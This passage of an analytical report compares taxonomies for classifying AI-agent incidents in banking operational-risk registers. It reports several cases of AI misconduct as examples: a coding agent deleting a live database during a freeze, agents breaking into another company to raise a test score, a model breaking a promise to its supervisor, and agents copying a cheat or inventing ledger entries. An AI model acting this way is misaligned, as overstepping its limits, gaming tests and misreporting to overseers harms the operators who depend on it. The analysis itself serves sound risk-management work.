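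Slattery and colleagues independently support part of the finding. Only 7% of the frameworks they reviewed included multi-agent risks, and the average framework covered eight of the 24 subdomains. But more than 75% covered some kind of failure or limitation of AI systems. The frameworks therefore cover agents, and especially groups of agents, less than they cover AI failures in general.

Covering agents is also different from covering their behavioural failures. OWASP's list counts as a close match in the Eticas comparison, although several of its entries require an attacker.

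### Six failures under seven schemes

Classifying the same failures under several schemes shows what each scheme can separate. Three of the six failures below come from real incidents and three from experiments. Imagining an equivalent failure at a bank helps in classifying the experimental ones.

- *Deleted database.* Replit's coding agent deleted live records during a freeze.
- *Mistaken payment.* Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger about a thousand times as many tokens as intended.
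- *Break-in.* OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to improve their score on a test.
- *Wrong goal.* The CoinRun agent ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. At a bank, a fraud agent keeps blocking foreign payments while domestic fraudsters empty accounts.
- *Broken promise.* A version of o3 promised a supervisor not to use a tool and then used it. A bank's agent could do the same with a tool for editing records.
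- *Copied cheat.* Vaid's agents copied a cheat that the system had accepted from a teammate. At a bank, reconciliation agents copy a colleague's invented entry.

The first table covers the Basel table, a plain cyber register and OWASP's list. The plain register has rows for loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, regardless of who caused the loss. Several of these classifications are debatable.

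| Failure | Basel table | Plain cyber register | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted database | Execution, delivery and process management | Availability | Rogue Agents |
| Mistaken payment | Execution, delivery and process management | No row | Tool Misuse and Exploitation |
| Break-in, for the agents' owner | Clients, products and business practices, at a stretch | No row | Rogue Agents |
| Wrong goal | External fraud, or clients, products and business practices | No row | Rogue Agents, loosely |
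| Broken promise | Execution, delivery and process management, if it costs money | No row | Rogue Agents |
| Copied cheat | Execution, delivery and process management | Integrity | Cascading Failures |

The next table applies the four alternatives. The brackets give the part of the system that GovTech's scheme would probably name.

| Failure | Politano | GovTech | MIT subdomain | AI-GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
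| Deleted database | Autonomous policy violation | Agent failure (file management) | Misalignment | AI Behavior & Authority |
| Mistaken payment | Autonomous policy violation, if it broke a limit | Agent failure (business transactions) | Lack of capability or robustness | AI Behavior & Authority |
| Break-in, for the agents' owner | Autonomous policy violation | Agent failure (code execution) | Misalignment | AI Behavior & Authority |
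| Wrong goal | External fraud | Agent failure (underlying model) | Misalignment | AI Behavior & Authority |
| Broken promise | Autonomous policy violation | Agent failure (tool use) | Misalignment | AI Behavior & Authority |
| Copied cheat | Autonomous policy violation | Agent failure (how the agents are connected) | Multi-agent risks | AI Behavior & Authority |

The plain cyber register has a row for only two of the six failures. The Basel table can classify all six, but it would group four of them with mistyped amounts. The alternative taxonomies have a suitable category for nearly every failure.

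These taxonomies are much weaker at separating one behavioural failure from another. AI-GRACE puts all six failures under one heading, even though a sandbox would help with the break-in and new training data would help with the wrong goal. GovTech also classes all six as agent failures, but an analyst can still tell them apart by the part of the system involved. A bank that adopted AI-GRACE's heading would need finer categories beneath it, or at least a good description of the cause in each entry.

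### Whether an agent can commit internal fraud

The broken promise is the hardest case for the Basel table. If an employee broke that promise and cost the bank money, the bank could file the loss under internal fraud. The Basel Committee's definition includes acts intended to get round company policy and requires that they involve "at least one internal party".

A bank could argue that an agent qualifies, because it works inside the bank with the bank's credentials and the definition does not mention employees or persons. The definition also refers to acts "of a type intended to defraud", which might describe the kind of act rather than the state of mind behind it.

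This reading is strained. The Committee marks some of its examples, such as unreported transactions, as "intentional", and others, such as bribes and embezzlement, make sense only for someone who stands to gain. A "party" also normally means a person or organisation that can be held responsible. If the bank filed the loss as internal fraud, it would inflate its count of dishonest staff and might look for a culprit who does not exist. The loss fits better under execution, delivery and process management, unless an employee told the agent to lie.

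But that row separates cases that need the same check. Kerviel's false explanations belong under internal fraud, while an agent's would be filed with typing errors, although asking an outside source could expose both. A tag for false reports would group them without anyone having to decide whether the agent meant to deceive.

Slattery and colleagues avoid part of this problem because their definition of intent does not require a mind. A risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. But the definition does not specify whose goal counts, so two coders might classify the broken promise differently. One might consider the model's goal and call it intentional, because the model could finish its task only by using the forbidden tool. Another might consider the supervisor's goal and call it unintentional.

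### When the category depends on the cause

The mistaken payment is hard to classify for a different reason. People disagree about why it happened, and the agent's developer denied that there was a trick. Each possible explanation leads to different categories.

| Explanation | Basel table | Politano | GovTech | AI-GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal error | Execution, delivery and process management | Autonomous policy violation | Agent failure | AI Behavior & Authority |
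| Crash | Execution, delivery and process management, or system failures | Autonomous policy violation | Tool or resource malfunction | Operational Resilience |
| Trick by the stranger | External fraud | Unauthorised execution | External manipulation | Cybersecurity |

Staff would usually have to choose a category on the day they discovered the payment, before anyone had examined the logs. The more a scheme depends on the cause, the more likely they are to be guessing when they first choose. Only a plain description, such as "payment far above the intended amount", would be correct under all three explanations.

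The case of the wrong goal shows why the cause is still worth recording. Domestic fraudsters took the money, so external fraud is an accurate event type, but it doesn't record that an agent was watching the wrong payments. Politano's method works well here because the bank can record external fraud as the event and the agent's misdirected training as the cause. However, he suggests OWASP's list as a starting point for causes, and the bank would have to add its own entry because the list has none for a goal that an agent learned wrongly in training.

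Hugging Face can easily classify the break-in as external fraud and a loss of confidentiality, but OpenAI suffered neither. If OpenAI had to pay compensation, the closest Basel category would be the one for failures towards clients and flaws in products, although the victim of a break-in need not be a client and the agents were taking a test.

The copied cheat could be counted as several small losses or one large one. Suppose 20 reconciliation agents copy the same invented entry, and each copy costs the bank €3,000. Each loss falls below the Basel threshold of €20,000, but counted as one event with a common cause, they total €60,000. A heading for multi-agent risks might prompt an investigator to look for the connection. AI-GRACE would be less help because it assesses one use of AI at a time, and Cuneo and colleagues concede that interacting agents may cause effects beyond the scope of a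 single assessment.

### What the category changes

The choice of classification scheme can make a large difference, as in the case of the fraud agent with the wrong goal. The table lists the likely consequences under each scheme, although a well-run bank could do more than the category calls for.

| Scheme and entry | Likely owner | Evidence that would support the entry | Likely response | How the bank would count it |
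|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel: external fraud | Fraud department | Customers report stolen money | Stricter identity checks | As another theft |
| Basel: model error | The model's owner | The agent misses far more fraud than expected | Retraining | With mis-selling and product flaws |
| Plain cyber register: no row | Nobody | None | None | Not at all |
| OWASP: Rogue Agents | Security team | The agent departs from its purpose | Closer monitoring, or suspension | With compromised agents |
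| Politano: external fraud, with a separate cause | The business for the theft, engineers for the cause | Stolen money, then an investigation of the agent | Compensation and retraining | As a theft that the bank can trace to the agent |
| GovTech: agent failure | Whoever the bank chooses | A fault in the agent's model and a resulting hazard | The controls that GovTech lists for that risk | With other agent failures |
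| MIT: misalignment | Whoever the bank chooses | The agent pursued a goal that the bank did not want | Whatever the bank chooses | With other misaligned behaviour |
| AI-GRACE: AI Behavior & Authority | The department that runs the service | A failed test, or a bad outcome for customers | New tests and limits | As one linked scenario |

The two Basel entries are the most useful to compare because both are defensible. A fraud department that sees another theft may tighten its identity checks and leave the agent watching foreign payments, while a model owner who sees a model error is much more likely to test the agent on domestic frauds.

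Cuneo and colleagues distinguish an agent's account of an action from the authoritative record of what happened. In their bank, a log entry that reads "payment sent" is evidence that the payment succeeded only once someone has matched it to the payment system. The same check could expose the entries that the reconciliation agents invented.

The same failure rate can be more or less serious depending on its cause. Galdon Clavell and colleagues measure how often a model leaks personal data. If the user has just typed the data into the conversation, they give the highest severity rating when the model reveals it in at least 60% of trials. If the model recites data it memorised in training, that rating starts at 30%, because the user has no idea that the exposure is possible. A register that recorded only "data leak, 40%" would not contain enough information to choose the severity rating.

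### The costs of a richer scheme

More categories give people more to disagree about. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement was only 0.31 for the severity of the harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU's AI Act, measured by weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises near misses less than large disagreements.

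Ten incidents is a very small sample, and neither figure measures agreement about causes. The disagreement is still a warning, because these reviewers knew the subject and used the same instructions. The MIT group suggests that incomplete incident reports partly explain it, and a bank's first report of an incident will often be incomplete too. Human coders also often disagreed about a simpler question in the study of company disclosures by Saeri and colleagues.

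No study has checked whether outside users of the MIT repository would classify new risks consistently. When its own coders recorded who or what had caused each risk they classified, they put 21% under "other", either because the cause was ambiguous or because people and AI had caused the risk together. The refund agent is arguably such a case, since a manager chose the target and the agent found an unwelcome way to meet it.

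The MIT subdomains also overlap, so the database deletion could count as misalignment, because the agent ignored the freeze, and as false information, because it gave wrong advice about recovery. A bank that adds up the subdomains will count that incident twice. If the bank allows only one category, as Politano does for events, its record may omit the false advice. Cuneo and colleagues' linked scenarios avoid both problems, but someone has to maintain the links.

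Classifying incidents also takes work. In the MIT test, each incident needed 16 judgements: ten on severity, three on causes and one for each of three other classifications. A bank with 1,000 agent incidents a year would need 16,000 judgements a year. GovTech's scheme is lighter, as it assigns each risk a part of the system, a failure mode and a hazard.

A language model could do some of this work. After the MIT researchers clarified their instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the reviewers' final answers on all five classifications at least as well as the reviewers had originally agreed with each other. But the researchers had revised the instructions using the same ten incidents, so the result may overstate how well the model would do on new ones. Even a consistent model cannot supply a cause that the incident report leaves out.

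### Cyber as one tag among several

A bank can avoid some of these drawbacks by keeping a single event category and adding tags. Climate-related losses, for example, fall into several event types, because a flood can damage buildings, a power cut can stop payments, and a false claim about a green investment can lead to a lawsuit. The Basel Committee suggests that banks could flag these losses where feasible, and does not add an eighth event type for them.

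The EBA's flag for cyber-attacks works the same way. The EBA's scheme for classifying losses is now EU law, and A&O Shearman's *Final technical standards on operational risk calculation and reporting under CRR3* (2026) reports that the regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal. The flags are compulsory, according to A&O Shearman's *EC adopts delegated regulation on RTS on operational risk requirements under CRR*.

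For AI agents, a bank would need at least two more fields, one for whether an agent was involved and one for whether an attacker was. The attacker field should allow "not yet known". The refund agent's entry could then change as follows.

| Field | When staff open the entry | After the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Refunds without a valid claim | Refunds without a valid claim |
| Event type | Execution, delivery and process management | Execution, delivery and process management |
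| Cause | Not yet known | The agent's target rewards refunds |
| Attacker | Not yet known | No |
| Impact | At least £50,000 | £300,000 |
| Tags | AI agent | AI agent |
| Owner | Head of customer service | Head of customer service |

If the investigators had found a fraudster's email instead, they would have added the cyber tag, changed the event type to external fraud and made the security chief responsible for the filter. The entry would have stayed in the same register under the same description, so a manager could still compare the two kinds of case.

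Tags have weaknesses too. Nobody owns a tag, so each entry still needs a named owner. Totals for different tags can overlap because a loss can carry more than one. If four of a bank's losses carry the cyber tag, five carry the AI agent tag and two carry both, those tags cover seven losses, not nine. Staff may forget tags that do not affect their own work, and will probably forget more as the number of tags grows. The EBA used only two flags for environmental, social and governance risks to keep its scheme simple, and left banks free to add more detailed ones.

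A security department might fairly object that cyber risk will get less attention as a tag than as a heading of its own, since executives tend to read headings. But the bank can still report a cyber total by filtering its entries, and that total would include attacks that the Basel table spreads across several rows. Several classifications can coexist, as they do in the AI Incident Database, which records the technical and process factors behind incidents alongside the MIT categories and lets readers search the same incidents by either.
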